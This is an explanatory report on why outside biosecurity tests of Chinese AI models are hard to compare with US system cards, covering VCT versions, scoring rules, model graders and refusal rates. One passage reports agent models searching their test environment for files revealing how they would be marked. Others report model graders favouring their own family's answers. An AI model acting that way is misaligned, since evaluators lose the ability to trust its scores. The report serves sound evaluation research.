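# Why outside biological and chemical tests of Chinese AI models are hard to compare with US system-card results

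## What US system cards and outside tests of Chinese models report

Large language models learn a good deal of biology and chemistry from their training text, which raises the worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The main US developers test for this before release and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its known failings and the safety tests the company ran or commissioned.

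The best-known Chinese models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). Many are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Most published biological and chemical results for these models come from outside tests, which are run by someone other than the developer. To compare a GLM model with one of OpenAI's GPT models on dangerous biology, a reader therefore has to compare an outsider's report on GLM with OpenAI's report on its own model.

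### What goes into a system card

The biology and chemistry part of a card usually includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. A common one is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a US biosecurity non-profit. It measures how well a model troubleshoots practical virology work. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that the test is hard even for expert virologists, who with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

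Companies also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model, as a malicious user might, and judge how useful its help is. Some also run uplift trials, in which they give some participants the model and the rest only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on a task such as writing a plan.

Such a trial can be hard for an outsider to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the internet-only score, which was 25%. Ho and Berg point out that a fivefold threshold would then imply a score of 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100%. Anthropic published neither the scale's range nor the marking rubric. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but publishing the range would not.

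The mixture differs from company to company. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers uplift trials and red-teaming along with long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, knowledge questions, computational biology and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research tasks. On June 13, 2025, Ho and Berg published a count of the biorisk tests in the most recent card from each of three companies:

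| Developer | Models in the card | Biorisk tests | Automated benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The count is more than a year old, and all three companies have since released several generations of models, so the shares apply only to mid-2025. The totals are also small enough that one classification decision can shift a share substantially. Ho and Berg counted only closed-ended questions with automatic marking as benchmarks. OpenAI had one further test with open-ended answers and an automatic grader, and including it would raise the company's share from 50% to 75%.

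Benchmarks matter more for comparison than their number suggests, because they are the only tests in the cards that give figures anyone can easily compare across companies. They seem to matter much less for a company's final decision. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, found that most of the company's case rested on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right. But a group testing a Chinese model can repeat only the public benchmarks, on which Anthropic's case relied less, and not the judgement of a few specialists working from unpublished material.

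### Thresholds: High, CB-1 and CB-2

The biology section of a system card ends with a judgment on whether the model has reached a level of danger that the company defined in advance and therefore needs stronger safeguards. Each company uses its own scale of danger levels.

OpenAI's relevant level is "High", which Ho and Berg describe as the ability to give meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific or technical background. The level above it, "Critical", concerns meaningful help to well-resourced experts or groups of experts. In 2025, Ho and Berg judged that Google DeepMind and Anthropic set their equivalents of "High" at about the same threshold.

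Anthropic now uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy existing types of weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and applies if a model could replace, or greatly speed up, the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic based this verdict on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the whole set of tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic released it with the same expanded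 biological safeguards that it had put on its recent Fable models. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic relied on the Opus verdict, noting that Sonnet does less well on most of its tests.

Models with quite different capabilities can receive the same label. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 earlier in 2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model that barely reaches CB-1 would carry the same label. The definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so verdicts from June and September may rest on different wording.

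The verdict on biological risk is also largely the developer's own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. According to METR's summary (2026), its work covered only whether the model would speed up AI research. For Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers found that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, which they called highly concerning.

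Even US system cards are hard to compare with one another. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called for laboratories to cooperate so that each runs every test that any of them runs, partly to give readers comparisons. Ho and Berg had earlier complained that, outside a few public benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum, people rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's test.

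### Who tests Chinese models, and why

Outsiders run these tests because the developers have published so little. In June 2025 Ho and Berg looked at eight AI companies and found that four had released no information on whether they had run biorisk evaluations. The four were the US company xAI, the French company Mistral, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, the only Chinese companies in the sample.

Newer releases fit the pattern. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and outside researchers later carried one out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares CAISI's findings with what Z.ai had reported. Z.ai had made claims about coding performance but had reported no results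 on safeguards, cyber capabilities or the model's security when it acts as an agent.

None of the four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) appears to have since published biological results of its own, though the evidence for this is weak. *BioTIER*, a July 2026 SecureBio paper by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, briefly surveys the biosecurity evaluations that developers run on their own models. It says most frontier firms now run them, but the firms it goes on to describe are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A survey this short could miss a report in Chinese or a few lines in a technical paper.

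Among outside testers, CAISI most regularly tests Chinese and US models side by side. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from many developers but does not always name them. Its May 2024 evaluations covered five unnamed models from major laboratories, so their scores cannot be compared with a particular system card. SecureBio both writes and runs tests, and US companies use its VCT in their system cards, so it supplies evidence on both sides of the comparison. SaferAI, a French non-profit, and various academic groups also contribute results. Rival developers sometimes run internal tests on Chinese models.

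Ho and Berg suggest that third-party results may deserve more trust than a developer's own, because a worrying result brings delay and extra safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to test lightly or report little. They also note that outside evaluations appear less often and that the testers may not get a new model before its release. Early access matters less for an open-weight model, because testers can download the weights on the day they appear. But outsiders still lack the developer's knowledge of how the model was built and access to the versions that never leave the company.

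### What a model can do and what it will do

Tests of dangerous biology measure either capability or willingness, and published scores do not always make clear which. Capability is whether the model has the relevant scientific knowledge and can apply it correctly. Willingness is whether the model answers or refuses when a user makes a dangerous request.

Marshall and colleagues sort the existing evaluations by what they measure. Capability benchmarks test either knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions, or the ability to apply it to research tasks, as VCT does. Refusal tests measure a model's willingness to help, and uplift studies measure how people perform with AI help. In the one randomised laboratory trial that Marshall and colleagues describe, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI help did not do significantly better overall on virology-related laboratory work than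 novices without it. Many participants in both groups did not finish, which made a real difference hard to detect.

The CB-1, CB-2 and High capability levels describe what a person could achieve with a model's help. A company can place a model at one of these levels and still release it, relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. These safeguards include a tendency to refuse that is trained into the model's weights (model-level safeguards) and filters around the model that can stop a request or an answer (system-level safeguards).

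A model's willingness to answer can change without any change in its capability. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85%, because too many harmless questions were being blocked. Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology.

Much of the recent outside evidence on Chinese models concerns their willingness to answer sensitive questions. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 uses a private set of such questions and records whether the model answers and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. The capability half of the assessment covers cyber, software, science and mathematics, and includes biology only within general science question sets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology,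 chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 90.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. GLM-5.2 is evidently strong in science, but these scores cannot show whether it is above or below CB-1.

BioTIER, the SecureBio test, also measures willingness to answer. It contains 398 requests that a model should refuse from a general user and 144 harmless or borderline ones that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues ran 52 models through it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous requests, GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30%. CAISI used different questions and found the same order. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological requests less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested and much more often than the US ones. The ranking is fairly believable because two independent tests agree on it. Neither test shows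 how good the answers were, and Marshall and colleagues warn that their score ignores whether a reply was accurate, complete or usable.

CAISI's report calls a response "compliant" if it gives the user what they asked for, while BioTIER uses "compliance" on dangerous requests to mean refusing them. A high compliance figure is therefore a bad result in CAISI's report but a good one on BioTIER's dangerous requests.

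For an open-weight model, capability matters more than refusals in the long run. CAISI notes that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, and it treats its results from prompting alone as a lower bound on misuse. GLM-5.2's refusal of a third of BioTIER's dangerous requests is therefore of limited reassurance. The model's results on the tests behind a US verdict would be more useful, but they can't be inferred from a refusal rate.

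Outsiders do run capability tests on Chinese models too, and there the figures look as if they should sit beside those in a system card. They can still differ for reasons unrelated to what the models know:

- the questions, since two tests may share a name and contain different items;
- the scoring rules, the graders and the number of times the tester runs the test;
- refusals, which some testers count as wrong answers;
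- filters, which surround a hosted service and are missing when a tester runs downloaded weights;
- the copy of the model, including its version, any compression and the settings used to generate answers;
- the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation.

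## Tests that share a name but not their questions

Writers tend to use "VCT", short for Virology Capabilities Test, for four different question sets. SecureBio released the original in 2025 and a revised version, VCT-V2, in July 2026, and each has a smaller text-only subset for models that cannot read images. Readers may therefore compare two VCT scores without checking which questions each model answered.

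### The original test and its human baseline

SecureBio built the original with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. It has 322 questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop it. SecureBio describes the content as fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge for practical virology. Tacit knowledge is the know-how people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The questions focus on dual-use methods, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm, and leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

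The human baseline that most people quote is the experts' average of 22.1%. Each virologist answered only questions from their own fields, so this average combines scores on different sets of questions. A model answers all 322 questions, including those far from any one expert's speciality. An expert who did the same would probably score below 22.1%, so the baseline, if anything, favours the experts.

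Short tests also make individual human scores erratic. On another of its tests, SecureBio found that only one expert did as well as a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that expert had answered just two questions in their own field. For this reason, SecureBio also reports the percentage of experts a model outperforms. On the original VCT, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other frontier model in SecureBio's tests to do so.

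### VCT-V2 and its text-only questions

The clearest published description of the newer version is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a US company that used it. The report accompanies Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 other open models through a set of biology tests. Eight of the 13 models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and none was a closed US model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. This selection makes sense for a company about to publish a model's weights, since it wants to know what its model adds to those anyone can already download. It is less useful for comparing a Chinese model with a US system card.

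VCT-V2 is dated July 24, 2026 and has 279 questions, 43 fewer than the original. Reflection AI does not explain what changed. Models would score higher on V2 without knowing any more virology if SecureBio removed faulty questions, but lower if it removed questions that most models already got right. SecureBio may also have rewritten or replaced other questions. The simplest way to see how the changes affect scores would be to run one model on both versions.

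Of the 279 questions, 172 require an image, so a model that accepts only text cannot attempt them fairly. If they were all marked wrong, its score would mostly reflect its inability to read images. If it received the words without the picture, it would have to guess, and it would be unclear what the score measured. Reflection AI therefore gave all 13 models, including any that can read images, only the 107 questions that do not require an image.

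The subset leaves out most of the visual knowledge that the full test is meant to cover. Each question also counts for nearly one percentage point, compared with about a third of a point on the full test. Reflection AI warns that results on the subset should not be treated as performance on the full test.

It is less clear whether the text-only questions are easier. Experts averaged 21.1% on these 107 questions and 22.1% on the original test, which suggests that pictures make little difference to people. But the averages come from different versions of the test, so the one-point gap could have other causes. Reflection AI also does not say whether new experts took V2 or whether SecureBio recalculated the average from earlier answers. Models seem likely to score higher on the text-only questions because they can misread images, but an image can also contain a useful clue, and the difference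 probably varies from model to model.

### Two scores of 52%

In April 2026, before GPT-5.5's release, SecureBio tested it on the full original VCT, including images. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any leading model SecureBio had tested until then. Reflection AI later measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52% on the text-only questions of VCT-V2. Because the question sets differ, listing both results as "VCT scores" could mislead a reader into thinking that an open-weight Chinese model had caught up with a leading US one on practical virology.

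The two figures rest on mostly different questions. GPT-5.5 answered 322 questions and got about 167 right in an average run. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 107 and got about 56 right. Even if SecureBio kept all 107 unchanged from the original, GPT-5.5 answered at least 215 questions, two-thirds of its test, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was not given.

A score on a full test also says little about the score on its text-only part. On VCT-V2, where each question has equal weight, the full score is

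$$
A_{\text{full}} = \frac{107\,A_{\text{text}} + 172\,A_{\text{image}}}{279},
$$

where $A_{\text{text}}$ and $A_{\text{image}}$ are a model's accuracy on the text-only and image questions. A model with 60% on the text-only questions and 47% on the image questions would score 52% overall. So would a model with 45% on the text-only questions and about 56% on the image questions. On the text-only part, the first of these models would beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by eight points and the other would trail it by seven. These numbers are only an illustration, because GPT-5.5 took the original version, where the mix of questions may be different.

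SecureBio measured GPT-5.5's text-only score and plotted it in a chart but did not state it in the text, so readers can only estimate it by eye. An exact figure would remove the mismatch over images, but GPT-5.5's score would still come from the original test, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's comes from V2.

The mismatch could also mislead in the other direction. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% in Reflection AI's test, and anyone who ignored the difference in questions could report that a downloadable Chinese model had beaten GPT-5.5 by more than four points. GLM-5.2 might do better than GPT-5.5 on the same questions, but these two scores are not evidence either way.

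Scores within Reflection AI's own test are easier to compare because all 13 models answered the same questions under the same protocol. GLM-5.2 came first, followed by the open model Inkling 1T at 55.5%, then Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52%. Kimi K3 and the older Kimi K2.6 tied at 50.5%, although K3 came first on three other SecureBio tests in the same report. The ranking of the Chinese models therefore depends on the test, even under a single tester.

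### DeepSeek-R1's 38.6%

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still cites an older VCT score for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It compares the model's 38.6% on text-only questions with a human average of 22.6%, citing the 2025 paper that introduced the test. VCT-V2 came out the month after the report, so the 38.6% must be from the text-only subset of the original test.

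The human figure is harder to explain, because it is half a point above the usual 22.1%. It may be the experts' average on the text-only questions, which would make it the right baseline, or it may be a mistake. Remler does not say, though he mentions the text-only subset in the same sentence, which slightly favours the first explanation. The difference hardly affects his conclusion, since DeepSeek-R1 leads the experts by 16 points with his figure and 16.5 with the usual one.

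Remler's interpretation of the score is more open to question. He writes that, in practical terms, the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures, interpret DNA sequences and reason about pathogens better than trained virologists. The score supports only the narrower claim that DeepSeek-R1 picked the right set of statements more often than the average expert did on written questions about practical virology. The test involved no laboratory work or images.

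The figure gets repeated in comparisons it cannot support, partly because there is so little other evidence. Remler notes that the most rigorous studies of how AI could help with biological weapons consistently leave out Chinese models. TIME reported 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, apparently on the whole test. DeepSeek-R1's score seems to be a point higher than Gemini's, but DeepSeek-R1 skipped the image questions that Gemini had to answer.

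The same caution applies to DeepSeek's progress over time, because the questions changed between tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, both on text-only questions. Much of the 13.4-point rise is probably real, since the newer model is stronger in general, but how much comes from the revised questions can't be determined from these two scores alone.

### Grok's 61% to 67%

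The highest VCT figures come from a US developer's own tests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 12, 2026) reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* leaderboard lists an older model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 61%. It is the only model on that leaderboard, so its first place doesn't show how it compares with other models.

Readers cannot tell which question set these scores come from. xAI describes VCT as a multimodal test, which suggests that xAI included the image questions, but it gives no question count, version or human baseline. It cites the 2025 paper, which suggests that it used the original test. However, the card came out almost three weeks after VCT-V2, so xAI may have used the newer version. LLM Stats calls VCT a text benchmark, which is wrong for the full test and may be a labelling error.

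The scores are also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's. In April, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, the highest score it had seen from a leading model. Grok 4.1's reported 61% is nine points higher, though the model dates from five months earlier, in November 2025. The two scores could still be comparable if SecureBio never tested Grok 4.1, but it seems at least as likely that xAI used a different subset of questions, answer format or scoring rule. Refusals don't explain the gap, because SecureBio observed none from GPT-5.5 on this test.

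Readers can learn almost nothing from the gap between Grok 4.6's 67.4% and GLM-5.2's 56.4%. The difference between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 is more useful, since xAI presumably tested both the same way.

xAI also has an internal test called "Biosecurity VCT", on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. Despite the name, it is a separate set of questions. xAI combines items that the model should refuse with items that it should answer into a single accuracy figure, so the score reflects the model's caution as well as its knowledge. Anyone who copied 47.8% into a VCT table would make Grok 4.6 look weaker than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

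The table below sets out the scores and what each tester disclosed about the questions.

| Model | Score | Source of the score | Questions | Expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | SecureBio | Original, all 322 | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | Reflection AI | VCT-V2, 107 text-only | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | Reflection AI | VCT-V2, 107 text-only | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.6% | VCT paper, quoted by Remler | Original, text-only | 22.6%, origin unclear |
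| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI | Multimodal, version not given | Not given |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61% | LLM Stats | Not clear | Not given |

### Private question sets

Readers could settle many of these doubts by looking at the questions, but test-makers often keep them private. For example, SecureBio describes its World Class Biology benchmark as non-public. Reflection AI was able to run it, so SecureBio evidently shares some private tests with developers. CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions is more restricted, because US companies and academic groups cannot test their own models on it and publish comparable scores.

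Test makers keep questions and answers private because detailed answers or marking rubrics could help an attacker, and public questions would soon end up in training data. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what each tester discloses. The number of questions, the release date and the subset used are usually enough to show whether two scores are comparable. Reflection AI gives all of these for the VCT, and release dates for most of the other SecureBio tests it ran. Those dates show, for instance, that its copy of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test dates from July 9, three months after SecureBio ran a test of that name on GPT-5.5.

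### Leaked questions

If a model's training text included a test's questions and answers, the model may recall answers instead of working them out, which raises its score without any gain in skill. Leaks also distort comparisons over time, because newer models have had longer to pick up the material. Neither SecureBio nor Reflection AI reports a leak of VCT questions, so a leak of this test is only a possibility.

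Developers try to limit the problem through decontamination, or removing from the training data any text that overlaps with known tests. Reflection AI lists this step for both Beam's initial training data and its later reinforcement-learning tasks. But a developer can only filter out questions it has a copy of, so it could miss a private test that had leaked onto an obscure web page.

Testing a model through a company's hosted service can expose the questions, because the tester has to send each one to the company's servers. Remler points out that requests to the Chinese companies' services pass through infrastructure in China. With an open-weight model, testers can keep the questions private by running the weights on their own machines. They can't do this with a closed US model, so they depend on an agreement with the developer.

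When a model works as an agent with tools and files, answers can leak through the test environment. Reflection AI checked for this in two DNA-design tasks. Beam, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all sometimes searched their working environment, including for files that might reveal how the evaluator would mark them, but none found anything that would have helped. For the VCT, Reflection AI gave the models no tools and a single turn, so they could not search this way. The virologists behind the 22.1% average had the internet, so the human and model scores also differ in what help was allowed.

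### Saturated tests

Some older tests are what evaluators call saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. One example is WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge from 2024, on which xAI reports 90.9% for Grok 4.5 and 90.0% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on LAB-Bench's practical laboratory questions (80.7% versus 71.1%) and slightly higher on the VCT. It has almost certainly not become worse at biology, so the small drop on WMDP-Bio is probably noise near the top of the scale.

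A saturated test tends to hide gaps between models from different countries. If an outside group found that a Chinese model scored 90% on WMDP-Bio, it would match Grok 4.6. Both models would know most of the material in the test, but they might still differ on the harder, practical questions that are more likely to determine a developer's verdict.

A model can beat the human average long before a test saturates. The best open model in Reflection AI's comparison scored well over twice the expert average on the VCT-V2 text-only questions but still got more than four in ten wrong. SecureBio, which runs a public dashboard of its test results partly to spot when a test saturates, reports that frontier models have already passed the human-expert baselines.

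A small test can fail to separate the leading models even when their scores are well below the maximum. In Reflection AI's results on the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the top five models (four Chinese models and Beam) all scored between 60% and 61%, a spread of one question.

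## Scoring rules, graders and error bars

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and still publish different scores. Each tester has to find the model's choice in its written answer, decide whether that choice is right, and average the results over questions and runs. Testers do these steps differently, which can change a score by more than the gap between the models they are comparing.

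### Exact match and partial credit

A VCT question lists between four and ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones. Reflection AI scores the answers by exact match:

$$
\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]
$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selected. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a model that selects only four of five correct statements scores 0 on that question.

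An invented question shows how much the scoring rule matters. In it, a model must pick which of six statements could explain why a baker's loaf came out dense. Statements A, B and C are correct, and D, E and F are not. One model selects only A and B, while another selects all six.

| Scoring rule | Model that selects A and B | Model that selects all six |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the six statements judged correctly | 83% | 50% |
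| Share of the correct statements found | 67% | 100% |

Exact-match scoring gives both models zero. Marking each statement separately puts the cautious model well ahead, while counting only the correct statements found puts the model that ticked every statement ahead.

Exact match also tends to widen the gaps between models. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right on $0.9^6$, or about 53%, of questions. At 85% per statement, it gets all six right on 38%, so a five-point gap in accuracy per statement becomes a 15-point gap in the score. The widening is probably smaller in practice, since a model that misreads a question is likely to get several statements wrong at once.

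Partial credit would produce much higher VCT scores for the same answers, which is one possible reason xAI's figures for Grok are so far above SecureBio's for GPT-5.5.

Reflection AI used another method for WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 four-option questions on hazardous chemistry. It checked which letter from A to D the model rated most probable as the next piece of text after the question, and counted that as the answer rather than having the model write one. This rules out misreading the answer, but it also gives the model no chance to reason first, which probably hurts models trained to think at length. Testers need access to the model's probabilities, which they have with downloaded weights but may not have with a closed model. GLM-5.3 scored highest in Reflection AI's comparison, at 78.2%, but that score is not comparable with a system-card score from a model that reasoned before answering.

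### Answers the software could not read

Most benchmarks use a short program, called a parser, to find the final answer in a model's text. Reflection AI ran the VCT with Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. The prompt tells the model to write "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where the second word is a placeholder for the options it has chosen. Some models copied the dollar sign along with their letters, and the parser treated those answers as missing, although the choice would have been clear to a human reader. Reflection AI removed the dollar sign before parsing for every model and left the exact-match rule unchanged.

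Reflection AI does not report how many points this fix added. A model that copied the sign in a tenth of its answers, and was right in half of those, would lose five points, more than GLM-5.2's 4.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same test. Because a missing answer counts as wrong, this kind of error can only lower a score, and it affects some models more than others. Developers can more easily notice it in their own models because they know roughly what score to expect. An outsider testing an unfamiliar model could easily accept the low score as accurate.

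CAISI found that the answer format also mattered in mathematics. Scores were 5–10% lower without the Z.ai prompt CAISI used, which tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. CAISI does not say whether the model solved fewer problems without the prompt or only gave answers that were harder to mark.

Testers also have to decide how to score unfinished attempts. On the VCT, Reflection AI gives no credit for an answer cut off by the length limit. On one of its DNA-design tasks, it left out attempts that ran out of time. Beam passed 23 of the 28 remaining attempts, or 82.1%. Counting the two timed-out attempts as failures would have given 23 out of 30, or 76.7%. Reflection AI also reports a more generous measure, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Beam scored 100% on that measure.

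### Model graders

A parser cannot mark a written explanation, and expert biologists are slow and expensive, so testers often use a model grader, a language model that checks each answer against a reference answer or a marking rubric. Reflection AI used three model graders for World-Class Biology, SecureBio's 96-question test of advanced research problems. They were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An answer counted as correct if at least two of the three graders marked it so.

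Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, two of the three jurors, helped grade Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, newer models from their own families. All three jurors were also among the 13 models compared, so each graded its own answers. Kimi K3 came first with 47.9%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 43.4%, and Beam scored 37.9%. If Kimi K2.6 favours its successor, some of Kimi K3's lead is due to that bias.

There is good evidence that models favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine, a field close to biology. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average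 rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, and a marking rubric did not remove the effect. Naming the model behind each answer weakened the bias slightly, which suggests that the models respond to something in the writing itself.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined a situation closer to Kimi K2.6 grading Kimi K3. Its judges chose the better of two answers to general prompts. They never judged their own answers, but some of the answers came from other models in the same family. Each of the four families got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other families' judges (7.6 points for Qwen). Judges seemed to prefer text they could easily predict. Allowing for this cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though the researchers do not claim that familiarity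 causes the effect.

If researchers only check how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than other families' answers, they mostly measure which family writes better answers. On that measure, the same study found that Qwen looked strongly biased and the Chinese model family Yi almost neutral. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, both families showed a bias of 7.6 points.

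Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78% harsher on its own family than the other judges were, while Gemma and Llama judges were more lenient with theirs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge images as well as text, nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models showed a preference within the family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges also tend to give their own families higher scores, even after allowing for quality. A system card in which a company's own model grades the written answers is therefore open to the same doubt as Reflection AI's jury.

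The bias in World-Class Biology is probably smaller than in most of these studies. Ranking answers by overall quality depends heavily on taste, whereas Reflection AI's jurors had a rubric listing the required content and the relevant scientific errors. The rubric may not be enough to prevent bias, since Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that found self-preference even under yes-or-no criteria. The majority vote helps more, because one biased juror changes the result only when the other two disagree. If GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B split on 10% of Kimi K3's answers, Kimi K2.6 could add at most ten points to K3's score, and probably far fewer, because an unbiased juror would also have accepted some of those answers. A few points would not erase Kimi K3's ten-point lead over Beam, but they could explain much of its 4.5-point lead over Qwen 3.8 Max. Reflection AI could settle this by having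 unrelated models regrade the same answers.

For another DNA-related task, Reflection AI averaged the jurors' scores instead of taking a vote. A juror that always scored nine points too high would raise every result by three points.

Graders can also disagree with human experts, and there is little evidence on this in biology. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of biological discovery in which a model grader scored answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, and three human experts checked its work. The grader passed a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human marker. But checking an answer against a known correct one is easier than judging an open-ended solution to a research problem.

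Model graders agree with people best when they only decide between right and wrong. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark short science answers. It agreed strongly with experts on two-way decisions but less on finer scales. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), dropping partial credit raised agreement between graders and humans by about 20 points, though it stayed at least 12 points below the best agreement between humans. World-Class Biology's verdicts of correct or incorrect are therefore more trustworthy than the graded scores on the DNA-related task.

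*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls on developers to disclose human graders' qualifications, affiliations and any training. Reflection AI discloses its jurors and voting rule, but not how often the jury agreed with human biologists. An outsider would need that rate to know how much error the jury adds.

### Scores that point in different directions

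Even a perfectly reliable grader may measure something other than what a reader expects. In CAISI's biology safeguards test, model graders classify whether a response fully complies with the request, and a separate measure of detail gives the percentage of relevant keywords in the response. Neither checks accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer with the right vocabulary would score well on both.

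Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, turns errors into a mark of safety. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes two tests of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. The lab averages a model's error rates on the two tests and calls the result a safety score:

$$
\text{Safety score} = \frac{(1 - a_{\text{BioLP}}) + (1 - a_{\text{ProtocolQA}})}{2},
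$$

where each $a$ is the model's accuracy on that test. The reasoning is that a model that troubleshoots badly is less useful to an attacker. The lab's published accuracies give these scores:

| | BioLP-Bench accuracy | ProtocolQA accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 19.4% | 85.9% |
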